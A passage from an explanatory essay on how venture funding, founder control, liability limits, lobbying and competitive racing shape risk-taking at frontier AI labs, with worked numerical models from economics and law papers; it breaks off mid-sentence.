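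Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, before releasing its chatbot Claude in March 2023. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about the dangers of AI, led the first round, so much of the money for the riskiest stage came from wealthy individuals.

These founders have a point about private money. Shareholders in a public company would see quarterly accounts with large costs and no sales, and many would object. Investors in a private lab have agreed to the plan, and usually can't sell easily if they change their minds.

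However, private money mostly postpones the need for sales. An investor who bought into Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion needs it to be worth $320 billion, before dilution, for a tenfold return, and it is hard to see how a lab could reach that value without selling something or being bought by a company that will. Most of the investors also have funds with ten-year lives. Thinking Machines released its first product, a tool for customising AI models, about three months after its large funding round. A founder's statement about freedom from commercial pressure is better evidence of what the founder wants than of what will happen when the money runs low.

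These rounds also don't fit the staged-bet theory well, because the first payment in the theory is small. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf recognise that investors sometimes provide more money at the start to protect a company from a later shortage of funds. But investors then can't save that money if early results are poor, which can make a very uncertain project a bad bet. A lab's backers could reply that $1 billion is small compared with the $65 billion Anthropic raised in a single round in 2026. That is reasonable if they are prepared to stop after the first billion.

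### What happened to funded companies

If the argument is right, companies with venture funding should fail often and occasionally grow enormously. Kerr and colleagues compared new American firms that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with other new firms from the same industries and founding years that started with similar numbers of employees. By 2007, 75% of the venture-funded firms had closed, against 66% of the others. But even after counting the jobs lost at closed firms, the venture-funded group had 364 jobs for every 100 it started with, while the other group had 67.

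This comparison can't show that the money caused the growth, because venture investors look for companies that are likely to grow, and those companies might have done better anyway. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2011) reduces this problem in its study of angel investors. It uses the records of two large American angel groups, Tech Coast Angels in southern California and CommonAngels in Boston, covering companies that asked for money between 2001 and 2006.

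At Tech Coast Angels, members recorded their interest in each company before the group decided whether to invest. About 64% of companies attracted no interest at all. The group funded 17% of companies that interested 15 to 19 members and 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. The jump occurred because members invested together and a deal needed enough of them to go ahead. Companies just above the threshold looked much like those just below it in size, industry, stage and the amount of money they wanted, so which side a company landed on was partly luck. At CommonAngels, the economists found a similar jump in funding as the share of members who gave a company a near-perfect score rose.

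The economists followed 130 companies from the two groups until the end of 2010. The funded companies were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely than the unfunded ones to have survived at least four years, and 16 to 18 points more likely to hold a patent. They also had 19 or 20 more employees on average. The economists then compared the companies above the threshold with those below it, whether or not they got money. Those above it were still more likely to survive, and they had more employees, more patents and faster-growing web traffic. They also seemed more likely to go public or sell for a good price, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

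This is the best evidence for the argument because it compares companies that the same investors found about equally promising. But the sample is small, and the threshold is rough enough that the economists trust it to show the direction of the effects but not their size. The two angel groups were also among the largest and best-organised in the country, so other angels probably help less. Tech Coast Angels usually looked for deals of $1 million or less, far smaller than a $2 billion first round.

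Companies above the threshold were no more likely to raise further funding later, which also fits poorly with a theory about money. The economists suggest that finance may not be the main thing angel groups provide. Members also give advice, make introductions and sit on boards, and the study can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of the money.

Lerner and Nanda summarise several attempts to test whether venture funding helps companies or just goes to better ones. One used the 1979 change in pension rules, which had nothing to do with the quality of new inventions, and found that more venture capital led to more patents. Another found that companies did better when a new airline route made it easier for their existing venture investors to visit. The investors' skill at picking companies can't easily explain that result, because they had chosen the companies before the routes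 opened. Lerner and Nanda also cite a mostly descriptive study of American patents from 1976 to 2017, in which venture-funded firms were two to four times as likely to have filed very influential patents.

### Cheap tests and expensive ones

The same economists have found limits to their argument. Venture money favours projects with cheap, informative tests, and these are not always the projects that matter most. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power and storage over the internet, so a new web company no longer had to buy servers before it knew whether it had any customers. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) used this as a natural experiment in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*. Using about 9,000 American start-ups that raised their first venture money between 2002 and 2010, they compared industries that could use Amazon's service, such as software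 and online retail, with those that gained little from it, such as drugs, energy and semiconductors.

First rounds in the industries that benefited became 15% to 27% smaller relative to those in other industries. Three years after the first round, companies in the two groups had raised the same total amount, so Amazon had lowered the cost of the test but not of the whole project. Investors responded by making more small investments in companies with younger, less experienced founders and dropping more of those companies after the first round. More of these companies failed, but among those that raised a second round, the rise in valuation was 15% to 20% larger. These results fit the theory's prediction that investors would back more long shots.

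Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf had expected cheap tests in one field to pull money away from others, because the supply of venture capital is limited in the short run. The later study found no sign of funds abandoning the other industries. The number of companies getting first-time funding each year rose from about 375 to over 700 in the industries that benefited from cheap tests, and from about 350 to 450 in the others. The others' share of newly funded companies fell from nearly half to about two-fifths.

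Lerner and Nanda still worry about the shrinking share of venture investment that goes to companies outside information technology. They cite estimates that, between 1991 and 2019, venture investments in software returned 24% a year before fees, against 17% for hardware, 13% for healthcare and 2% for clean technology. Charles River Ventures put its first fund, raised in 1970, into 18 companies, including makers of dog contraceptives and pig-farming equipment. By 2019, about 90% of its companies were in information technology.

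Their other two worries are about conditions that the experimentation argument depends on. The first is that many investors decide separately, but 50 of 985 venture firms raised half of all the money between 2014 and 2018, and most of the leading firms' partners work in or near San Francisco. Small funds need larger investors for later rounds, so they may avoid ideas that those 50 firms dislike. The second is that investors are willing to stop a bad project. Lerner and Nanda believe venture firms have become gentler with founders as they compete for deals, and they point to Uber, Theranos and WeWork, whose founders raised enormous sums with little supervision before losing their jobs. They acknowledge that this part of their argument is speculative.

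Ewens and colleagues found that, in industries where tests had become cheap, investors already active before 2006 became about a fifth less likely to take a board seat in the first round. Defenders of this lighter supervision answer that an investor with a hundred tiny stakes can't supervise them all, and that it may be sensible to wait until a company shows promise before spending time on it. That explains light supervision of a company that received a $500,000 cheque, but not of one that has raised billions.

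Another answer is that progress in one field can make tests cheaper in another. A new kind of nuclear reactor used to need a test plant costing up to $4 billion to show whether the design worked. TerraPower, a reactor company backed by Bill Gates, could simulate its design on supercomputers first. Financial booms may help too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that, among start-ups first funded between 1984 and 2004, those funded when money was plentiful failed more often. But those that went public were worth more when they did, and they held more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that some very new and expensive technologies may need a boom to get started.

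### Is frontier AI an exception?

In its early years, frontier AI fit this theory quite well, though it looks like the kind of technology that venture funds would neglect under the theory. Like a new reactor or battery, it needs huge sums before it earns anything. But the early tests were cheap and informative, because researchers could use small models to predict how larger ones would behave. A lab can also deliver a finished model over the internet, so it learns quickly whether people want it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and knew within weeks that people wanted it.

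Today's tests are much more expensive. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a test with a 50% chance of a good result, and then $100 billion on a second stage that would succeed half the time. By the formula above, success has to be worth more than $240 billion. With Anthropic valued at $1.6 trillion in November 2026, investors can believe success would be worth that much, and the bet may well be a good one.

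But venture funds aren't the only ones who would take a bet with those odds. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft can afford it, and all three have spent heavily on frontier AI. The claim that venture money pays for what others refuse is most convincing for an unproven lab's first few hundred million dollars of funding, and for labs like LeCun's that are trying a method the leaders have neglected. It's much less convincing for the next, larger version of a model that already sells.

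The argument also assumes that when an experiment fails, only its investors lose. If Google had failed, Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins would have lost $25 million and almost nobody else would have been affected. The $8.9 million calculation is right for a project like that, where the investors bear all the losses, but it leaves out any harm a failed experiment might do to others.

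## The case against: investors push founders into risks that others bear

Broughman and Wansley think that venture investors now regularly persuade founders to take risks borne partly by employees, customers and the public. When Google was a start-up, by contrast, only its investors stood to lose much. For most of the thirty years before Broughman and Wansley's work, scholars had taught that investors keep reckless founders in check.

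### From restraining founders to persuading them

In the older theory, which goes back to the economist William Sahlman in 1990, an investor in a start-up has two worries. Before the deal, founders know more about the company than the investor does, and those with the worst companies are the most eager to sell shares. After the deal, founders may spend the money on themselves. Investors can reduce these risks by paying founders mainly in shares, funding the company in stages and holding preferred stock. Founders who doubt their own company are unlikely to accept a low salary and shares that pay out only after the investors' shares do.

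But preferred stock can also tempt founders to gamble, as the $240 million offer for Saltmarsh showed. Sahlman and the law professor Ronald Gilson both saw this danger and relied on investors with board seats to stop founders from taking too much risk.

Broughman and Wansley think investors want more risk than founders do, because investors can spread their bets and founders can't. Investors can't require risk-taking by contract, since no court could judge whether a founder had been bold enough. Instead, the two sides reach an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues the risky strategy, and in return the investor lets the founder sell some shares early, keep the job if things go badly and have a soft landing if the company fails. Investors have reason to keep their side because one who breaks the bargain with a founder will have trouble attracting others.

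### The two-round model

The two law professors show how this could work with an invented start-up that needs $20 million and raises it in two rounds of $10 million. After the first round, the founder chooses a cautious or a bold strategy. Early results then turn out good or bad, with even odds. After the second round, final results also turn out good or bad with even odds, and somebody buys the company. Each of the four outcomes has a 25% chance.

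| Early results | Final results | Sale price, cautious strategy | Sale price, bold strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | $12 million | $0 |
| Bad | Good | $25 million | $50 million |
| Good | Bad | $20 million | $0 |
| Good | Good | $75 million | $150 million |
| Average | | $33 million | $50 million |

The bold strategy is worth more on average, but half the time it leaves the company worthless. Investors with many other holdings care only about the average. The founder values each extra dollar less than the one before. In the model, the founder's satisfaction is the square root of the payout, so four times the money gives twice the satisfaction.

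If the investors buy common stock, the same kind of share the founder holds, the founder prefers the cautious strategy, even though the bold one would pay $40 million on average and the cautious one $23 million. The cautious strategy gives the founder a satisfaction score of 4.35, compared with 4.21 for the bold one. These figures are all before an adjustment for the first investor's stake, which affects both strategies equally.

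Now suppose the investors buy participating preferred stock, which lets them take their $20 million back first and then also share in whatever is left. Saltmarsh's investors had to choose between the two. Even under the cautious strategy, the founder now gets nothing in the two outcomes where the price is $20 million or less, and the scores become 2.41 for caution and 3.85 for boldness. Sahlman feared that preferred stock would turn founders into gamblers, which is what the investors in this model want.

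The founder still has to agree to the deal. Suppose one investor is a monitor, who steps in after bad early results and raises the company's value by a tenth, but takes away the founder's freedom to run it, which the founder values at $2 million. A founder-friendly investor never steps in, and may also offer to buy about 3% of the shares from the founder for $2 million if early results are good. The table shows each deal from the founder's point of view, with the uncertain payout converted into the guaranteed cash the founder would find equally attractive.

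| Deal with preferred stock | Average payout | Equivalent in guaranteed cash | Value of freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | $31.25 million | $13.7 million | $1 million | $14.7 million |
| Founder-friendly | $30 million | $12.7 million | $2 million | $14.7 million |
| Founder-friendly, with early share sale | $30 million | $15.2 million | $2 million | $17.2 million |

The first two deals are almost equal, with the founder-friendly one slightly better. The early sale is the deciding factor. It is at a fair price, so it costs the investor nothing on average, but it gives the founder $2 million in an outcome that would otherwise have paid nothing. The sale is worth about $2.5 million to the founder. A higher price for the shares would work less well because it would leave the founder owning more of a very risky company.

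Broughman and Wansley chose the numbers so that the first two deals would come out close, and say other numbers could give different results. Participating preferred stock has also become less common since 2008. Convertible preferred stock, which is more common, still pays founders most in a huge success, but it can discourage risk when the likely sale prices are near the price at which investors would convert.

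The model doesn't include harm to outsiders. The bold strategy is worth $17 million more on average but fails half the time. If each failure did more than $34 million of harm to the public, and the cautious strategy did none, the bold strategy would be worse for society as a whole. The investors and the founder would still choose it, because the harm wouldn't reduce their payouts. The victims couldn't collect damages, since the company is worth nothing when it fails.

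### Evidence of the bargain

Outsiders rarely hear what investors tell founders in private, so direct evidence is thin. In one case, Parker Conrad, founder of the insurance start-up Zenefits, recalled telling a board member from Andreessen Horowitz that he planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. The board member replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits later let people without licences sell insurance.

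According to court records, Good Technology, a maker of security software for phones, was running short of cash in March 2015 when it received a buyout offer of $825 million. Its directors turned it down because they expected an IPO to value the company at $1 billion or more. One venture investor on the board said he wouldn't sell for under $1.5 billion. The IPO never happened, and BlackBerry bought the company that September for $425 million, of which common shareholders got about $40 million. The common shareholders sued, and the judge found evidence that the directors' own financial interests had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary". The case settled for $52 million before trial.

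The chief executive had sided with the venture investors, and her stock options would have paid out only at a high price. This fits the theory well, but the people who lost were employees and other shareholders, so the case provides little evidence about harm to the public.

There is more evidence of what founders get from the bargain. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm estimated in 2021 that half of Series A and B rounds included some sale of founders' shares. Adam Neumann took $700 million out of the office-rental company WeWork through share sales and loans before its planned IPO collapsed. AI founders have had soft landings too. Inflection AI had raised more than $1.5 billion when Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models.

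### Risky strategies and their counterparts in AI

Inflection's third founder was Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who coined "blitzscaling" for growing very fast and accepting the disorder that results. Hoffman advises founders to hire with few checks, to launch products that embarrass them and to "let fires burn", which means ignoring any danger that won't destroy the company soon. PayPal, where he was an executive, put off dealing with illegal transactions while it was small. Broughman and Wansley accept that this approach may be sensible for a social network, but doubt that it is for products that can hurt people.

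The closest counterpart in AI is releasing a model before finishing the safety work. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish its safety documentation until August. But Elon Musk controlled xAI, so this is poor evidence that investors cause the haste.

Another strategy is to expand while losing money on every sale. A founder who relied on a bank loan would avoid this, because each new customer would make the debt harder to repay, but a venture investor may like it. Once a company has lost a great deal, only a huge success can make up for the losses, so the founder is no longer tempted by a modest one. The company also keeps needing the investors' money, which gives them power over it. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, criticised start-ups for expanding this way in a 2015 essay, written when he ran the start-up programme Y Combinator.

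In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because customers used it so heavily. But the comparison with AI is mostly loose, because labs spend much of their money developing the next model, and a lab can profit on every question it answers and still lose billions in a year. The effect on incentives is still similar. A lab that has spent tens of billions has to become enormous to justify the spending, and until it does, it has to keep investors willing to fund it.

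Some start-ups sell a product that is illegal or arguably illegal and hope that its popularity will change the law. Uber did this with taxi rules and Airbnb with limits on short-term rentals. Both asked users to pressure officials, and both became worth tens of billions of dollars. Aereo, which let people watch broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November.

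AI labs have done something like this with copyright. They trained models on huge numbers of books and web pages without permission and left the courts to decide whether that was legal. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books was lawful but that keeping the pirated copies was not. Few specific rules covered the most serious dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, so the more important fight has been over which rules lawmakers write.

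The last strategy is to price below cost to drive out rivals, then sell the shares to investors who expect the survivor to raise prices. The venture firm Benchmark made $5.8 billion on Uber, which ran huge losses in a price war with taxis and Lyft. American courts make predatory pricing cases very hard to win, because a plaintiff has to show that the company would probably have recovered its losses. Free chatbots look a little like this, but the parallel is the weakest of those discussed here because a lab that gives its product away can't hope to bankrupt Google.

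### Investors and AI law

Andreessen Horowitz invested in OpenAI and led the first funding round of Thinking Machines Lab. A safety law that slowed every AI company would cost such a firm money across its portfolio, so it has more reason to fight the law than an investor in one company.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, are the largest donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates). When it launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it had a budget of $100 million to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. By the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), its main committee had raised $75.5 million. All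 but about $500,000 of that came from Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each.

The group says it wants one federal policy on AI instead of different rules in each state, a goal that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as its main one. Its leaders also argue that fast development and light regulation matter for jobs and for competition with China, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported. The argument for a single set of rules is reasonable, since fifty different laws would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. But a lenient national law that cancelled state laws would leave the public with less protection than it has now.

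Its biggest fight was over a New York congressional seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The group spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

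After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest effort in those races, $4.8 million spent on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. By November it had just over $20 million left, and Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Such groups get their power from politicians' fear of them. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency committees on which Leading the Future modelled itself lost much of that power when their candidates lost.

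This is the clearest case of AI investors trying to change the rules that would hold companies accountable for risks to the public. It doesn't show that investors push the labs themselves to take risks. A third of the $75 million came from a lab's co-founder and his wife, and Anthropic, which also grew with venture funding, supports the other side.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

Even without lobbying, the law can't make a company pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion does $5 trillion of harm, at least $4 trillion goes unpaid, and its shareholders lose only their shares. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court's judgment against it can't be collected in full.

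This affects how careful a company is beforehand. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. It is worth $50 billion to society, which is 1% of $5 trillion. A company that cares only about money would pay less:

| Value of the company | Most it could pay after the disaster | Most it would spend on the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $120 million |
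| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| $5 trillion | $5 trillion | $50 billion |

If the measure costs $20 billion, the trillion-dollar company won't buy it, even though it is worth two and a half times its price. A young lab has even less reason to buy it. The table also greatly overstates what all three companies could pay after a disaster, because their shares would crash.

Friedman (2025) gives two disasters for scale in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, which a trillion-dollar lab might be able to cover. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and such a lab could pay about 6% of that.

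The victims could try to sue the investors, who may be the only people involved with money left. In *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Emily Strauss and Abraham Cable found that about a quarter of the active venture firms in their sample had faced at least one lawsuit between 2014 and mid-2025. Leading business courts hold investors liable only if they controlled the company or did something wrong themselves. Strauss and Cable support this limit because they think wider liability would undermine a way of investing that has produced a lot of innovation. But the limit also gives investors a reason to stay out of decisions about safety, since investors who don't control a company are hard to sue successfully.

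### Making the labs liable for one another

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that the other frontier labs should pay whatever the responsible lab can't. The proposal is based on American state insurance funds, in which the surviving insurers cover a failed insurer's customers. Each lab's share would depend on how risky that lab is.

Suppose five labs are each worth $1 trillion, and one causes $5 trillion of harm. It pays $1 trillion and goes bankrupt, which leaves $4 trillion for the other four. If the formula gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the bill, they owe $1.6 trillion, $1.2 trillion, $800 billion and $400 billion. The first two can pay only $1 trillion each, so the victims collect $4.2 trillion in total. That is far more than the $1 trillion they would get today, but it bankrupts two labs that may have done nothing wrong.

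The scheme is meant to make labs worry about having to pay for a rival's recklessness, which gives them a reason to watch the rival, agree on safety standards and share safety tools. They might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and charge the riskier members more.

One objection is that a lab might take less care if rival labs would pay for its mistakes. Friedman answers that the rivals would pay only after the responsible lab had spent all its own money. The public now bears the costs beyond that point, and rival labs are in a better position to object. Friedman allows that it may sometimes be unwise to let a lab fail, for instance if it is close to a breakthrough in safety, and suggests other triggers for the rivals' payments, such as a fixed sum.

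The formula is harder to defend. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, the shorter version published by Oxford's law faculty, suggests estimating risk from measures such as computing power and revenue from AI products, similar to how the US agency that insures bank deposits sets its charges. These reflect a lab's size better than how careful it is. A large, careful lab could owe more than a small, reckless one, and labs could most easily reduce what they owe by shrinking. The scheme also has no effect unless courts find the first lab liable, which could be difficult when a criminal has misused its model.

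### Founders who want more risk than their investors

Broughman and Wansley describe a cautious founder whom investors have to persuade to take risks. The founders of AI labs often don't fit that description. Elon Musk's and Dario Amodei's reasons for building AI, for example, have little to do with the terms of preferred stock. Friedman quotes Musk saying that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. He then decided that the technology was coming anyway, and said, "I'd rather be a participant." Amodei, who runs Anthropic, started the lab even though he puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 25%.

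In the model, a founder who doesn't mind risk chooses the bold strategy for its higher average payout, $40 million against $23 million, even when everyone holds common stock. The investors then don't need to persuade the founder. If the founder actively enjoys risk, the investors may be the cautious side, as the older theory held.

Broughman and Wansley reply that investors who backed only risk-seeking founders would miss many good companies, and that most start-ups have several founders, at least some of whom are cautious. They also argue that almost anyone with hundreds of millions of dollars on paper would like to turn some of it into cash. These arguments are persuasive for start-ups in general, but less so for a few labs whose leaders believe they are building the most important technology in history.

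A narrower version of the argument still holds. Bold founders need billions of dollars of other people's money, and investors choose whom to give it to. Investors who have promised never to interfere also can't restrain founders, which was their role in the older theory. So venture money can raise the risk to the public even if no investor asks a founder to hurry. In that case, the founder's ambition is the cause, and investors are at fault for funding it and giving up the power to say no.

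### Investors who own a share of everything

The institutions that invest in venture funds also own property, government debt and shares in thousands of companies. A disaster caused by one lab could cost them far more than the lab could earn them, so they seem to have a reason to insist on safety.

Suppose a pension fund has $500 billion, of which $1 billion is in a lab through a venture fund that is already in profit. Cutting the lab's safety testing would raise the value of that stake by 20%, or $200 million, but add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that wipes 10% off all the pension fund's investments. After the venture managers take their fifth of the gain, the pension fund would make $160 million. Its expected loss from the added risk is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so it should want the lab to keep testing.

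But the venture managers vote the shares, and they would collect $40 million. If they had $1 billion of their own in ordinary investments, the extra risk would cost them $1 million on average, so they should want the lab to go ahead.

The pension fund could refuse to invest in venture funds that back careless labs, but another investor would probably take its place. The pension fund would then give up $160 million and still face nearly the same risk of disaster. It could change the outcome only by acting with many other large owners, few of whom have much influence over a private company. Wide holdings can also give investors a reason not to slow AI down, if they expect it to raise profits across the economy.

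A portfolio also doesn't include everything that a disaster would destroy. Many of the people hurt might own no shares, and a death shows up in a pension fund's accounts only through its effect on markets. A venture fund may have sold its shares years before the harm occurs, which further weakens the incentive to prevent it. The objection is right about what the ultimate owners should want, but those owners have little power to get it.

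### Developers who would die too

If AI killed everyone, its developers and their investors would die too. They can't leave this risk to others, as founders and investors could in the Uber and Zenefits cases, and most people would want to avoid it even without the threat of a lawsuit.

But a founder who shares a risk bears only a small part of it. If a decision adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that everybody dies, the expected loss is about 8 million lives, and the founder's share is a thousandth of one life. People accept risks of that size for money, fame or adventure. The founder may get all three, while the other 8 billion people face the same danger without having agreed to it.

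A founder who believes, like Musk, that rivals will build the technology anyway may also think that stopping would hardly make anyone safer. It's difficult for outsiders to tell whether that is an honest judgment or a convenient one. The shared danger also doesn't discourage companies from risking disasters that most people in the industry would survive, such as an attack on a power grid or an engineered disease that kills millions. Liability and safety rules can still give companies a reason to be careful about those disasters, but they can't do much about extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

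## The case that investors matter little: founders and rivalry set the pace

In the summer of 2024, a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, questioned the common explanation that AI labs race because they are companies whose investors make executives put profit first, even if the executives know the dangers. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, asks whether investors have enough influence to make a lab build a dangerous model against its leaders' judgement.

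According to the post, markets favour companies that pursue profit, since others tend to go bankrupt or never find funding. But this pressure works on average and over many years. In the short run, investors often fail to stop a company from ruining itself, as happened with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Investors may strongly influence a lab's long-term strategy but have very little influence over whether it trains a particular model next month.

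Whether investors or the labs' leaders hold power affects what would make AI safer. If investors do, warning them about the dangers might change what the labs do, and so might rules that make dangerous projects less profitable. If the leaders have escaped their investors' control, these measures may not help much, and they could also use a very powerful AI for their own political ends.

One commenter replied that informal power probably matters more than formal rights. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no formal power to reverse the decision, but it offered to hire him and the staff. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The commenter added that OpenAI may also have worried about future funding from Microsoft and from other investors who were watching how it treated Microsoft.

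This is good evidence that an investor without a vote can defeat a board, but much weaker evidence that an investor can overrule a lab's chief executive, because Microsoft was backing the chief executive.

### Who controls the board

Investors need a majority on the board to formally overrule a founder. The board hires and fires the chief executive, approves large spending and decides whether to pursue a sale or an IPO. Preferred stock often lets investors block some of these decisions, but a veto doesn't let them replace a founder or order a change of plan.

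Investors used to get control of the board early. In 2010, venture capitalists told founders raising money that founders almost never kept that control after a Series A round. In *Founder Control*, Graham (2010) replied that this had been true ten years earlier, when the usual board had two founders, two investors and one independent member. By 2010 there were exceptions, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook. Graham co-founded Y Combinator and so had seen many of these negotiations.

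In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) measured how control of boards changed at 7,780 American start-ups between 2002 and 2017. After the second funding round, investors controlled 60% of boards at companies that first raised venture money in 2003, but about 25% at those that first raised it in 2013. The share controlled by founders and other executives almost doubled over the same period.

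Investors still tend to gain control of the board as a company grows. Across the whole sample, they controlled 20% of boards after the first round and 62% by the fourth. Between those rounds, usually neither side had a majority, and independent directors held the deciding vote.

Ewens and Malenko attribute the shift towards founder control mainly to bargaining power. Founders kept control more often in regions where venture firms had more uninvested money. They also gained control in industries where renting computers from Amazon had made it cheaper to start a company, because they needed less from investors. Frontier labs need more money than almost any earlier start-up, so by that reasoning investors should dominate them. If the labs' founders keep control anyway, it is probably because so many investors want to get in.

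Thinking Machines Lab is an extreme case of founder control. The Information reported in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that Mira Murati obtained what amounts to a full veto over the board in the company's $2 billion funding round. The veto covers decisions such as accepting an offer for the company, firing executives and setting their pay. Lawyers called this degree of control unprecedented but thought it might be spreading, and the venture investor Greg Sands had recently seen similar terms at a start-up making AI for defence.

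Investors agreed to these terms, perhaps as part of the bargain with founders that Broughman and Wansley describe. They also keep a source of power that doesn't depend on board seats, since a lab that spends billions a year will have to ask for more money. Murati's veto protects her from being fired, but it doesn't oblige anybody to pay for the next model.

### Scarce researchers

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues that researchers have more power than founders or investors. An AI technologist once told this investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but labs were still paying the best researchers $5 million or more a year. Labs can't quickly increase the supply by spending more, because researchers take years to train.

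Researchers have used this position to object to military contracts, ask the US financial regulator to investigate their own employer, and press executives to set up new oversight bodies. The investor expects them to care more about safety than their bosses do, partly because they have less reason to maximise the company's stock value above all else.

The essay also acknowledges that employees' power has limits. Probably no single employee can stop a release, leaders control the training budgets, and others replace those who resign in protest. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI suggests two more limits. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had the money and computers to put them to work, so their power depended partly on an investor's. They also used that power to bring back the chief executive, and it isn't clear that this favored caution.

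Researchers can also leave to start a safer lab, as the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence did. That gives them more say over how one lab behaves, but it also adds another competitor.

### Why a lab might race at a loss

Rivalry could set the pace whoever controls the labs. In 1942 some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to take that chance. He later decided to accept a risk of up to about three in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculations came out slightly lower. The scientists had no investors expecting a return, but they were in a race. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, compares the episode to AI development,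 while rejecting the idea that anyone could calculate the risk so precisely.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, mathematically model a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm expects a large reward for building AGI first. It must divide limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt all the firms.

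An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Lab A and Lab B can each be fast or careful. The lab that finishes first gains 100 points and the other gains nothing. If there is a catastrophe, each lab loses 250 points, whichever lab caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both labs are careful, 20% if one is fast and 30% if both are. Labs moving at the same speed are equally likely to win, and a fast lab beats a careful one nine times out of ten.

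If both are careful, Lab A has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an even chance of the prize, worth 45 points. The 10% chance of losing 250 costs it 25, which leaves 20. The other results follow in the same way:

| Lab A's expected result | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 20 | –42 |
| Lab A is fast | 22 | –40 |

Lab A does slightly better by being fast, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so both are fast and each expects to lose 40 points, when each could have expected to gain 20.

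At that speed, even the lab that builds AGI first expects to lose 5 points, because it has a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of losing 250. The lab that comes second has the same 30% chance of disaster and no prize, so it expects to lose 75. Quitting wouldn't help Lab A, because it would expect to lose 50 if Lab B carried on at full speed with a 20% risk of disaster.

In this example, a lab with no rivals would be careful, since it would expect to gain 65 points that way and only 30 by hurrying. The expected value of building AGI turns negative when a second lab joins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that in their model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. Once the market passes a critical size, firms expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026),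 the University of Chicago's public policy school: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe.

### What the result depends on

The example's result depends on its exact numbers. Going fast raises a lab's expected prize by 27 points and the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 300 points instead of 250, the extra risk would add 30 points of expected loss, and both labs would choose to be careful without any agreement.

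In some models, making the catastrophe worse does not change when players deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the risk enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of each player's decision. A lab would reason this way if it thought that slowing down would not change the danger. Whether it would be right probably depends on whether it is leading or far behind.

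It also matters how bad a lab's leaders think a rival's victory would be. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, another online post, gives a rule for two competitors. A lab should move money from safety to speed only if

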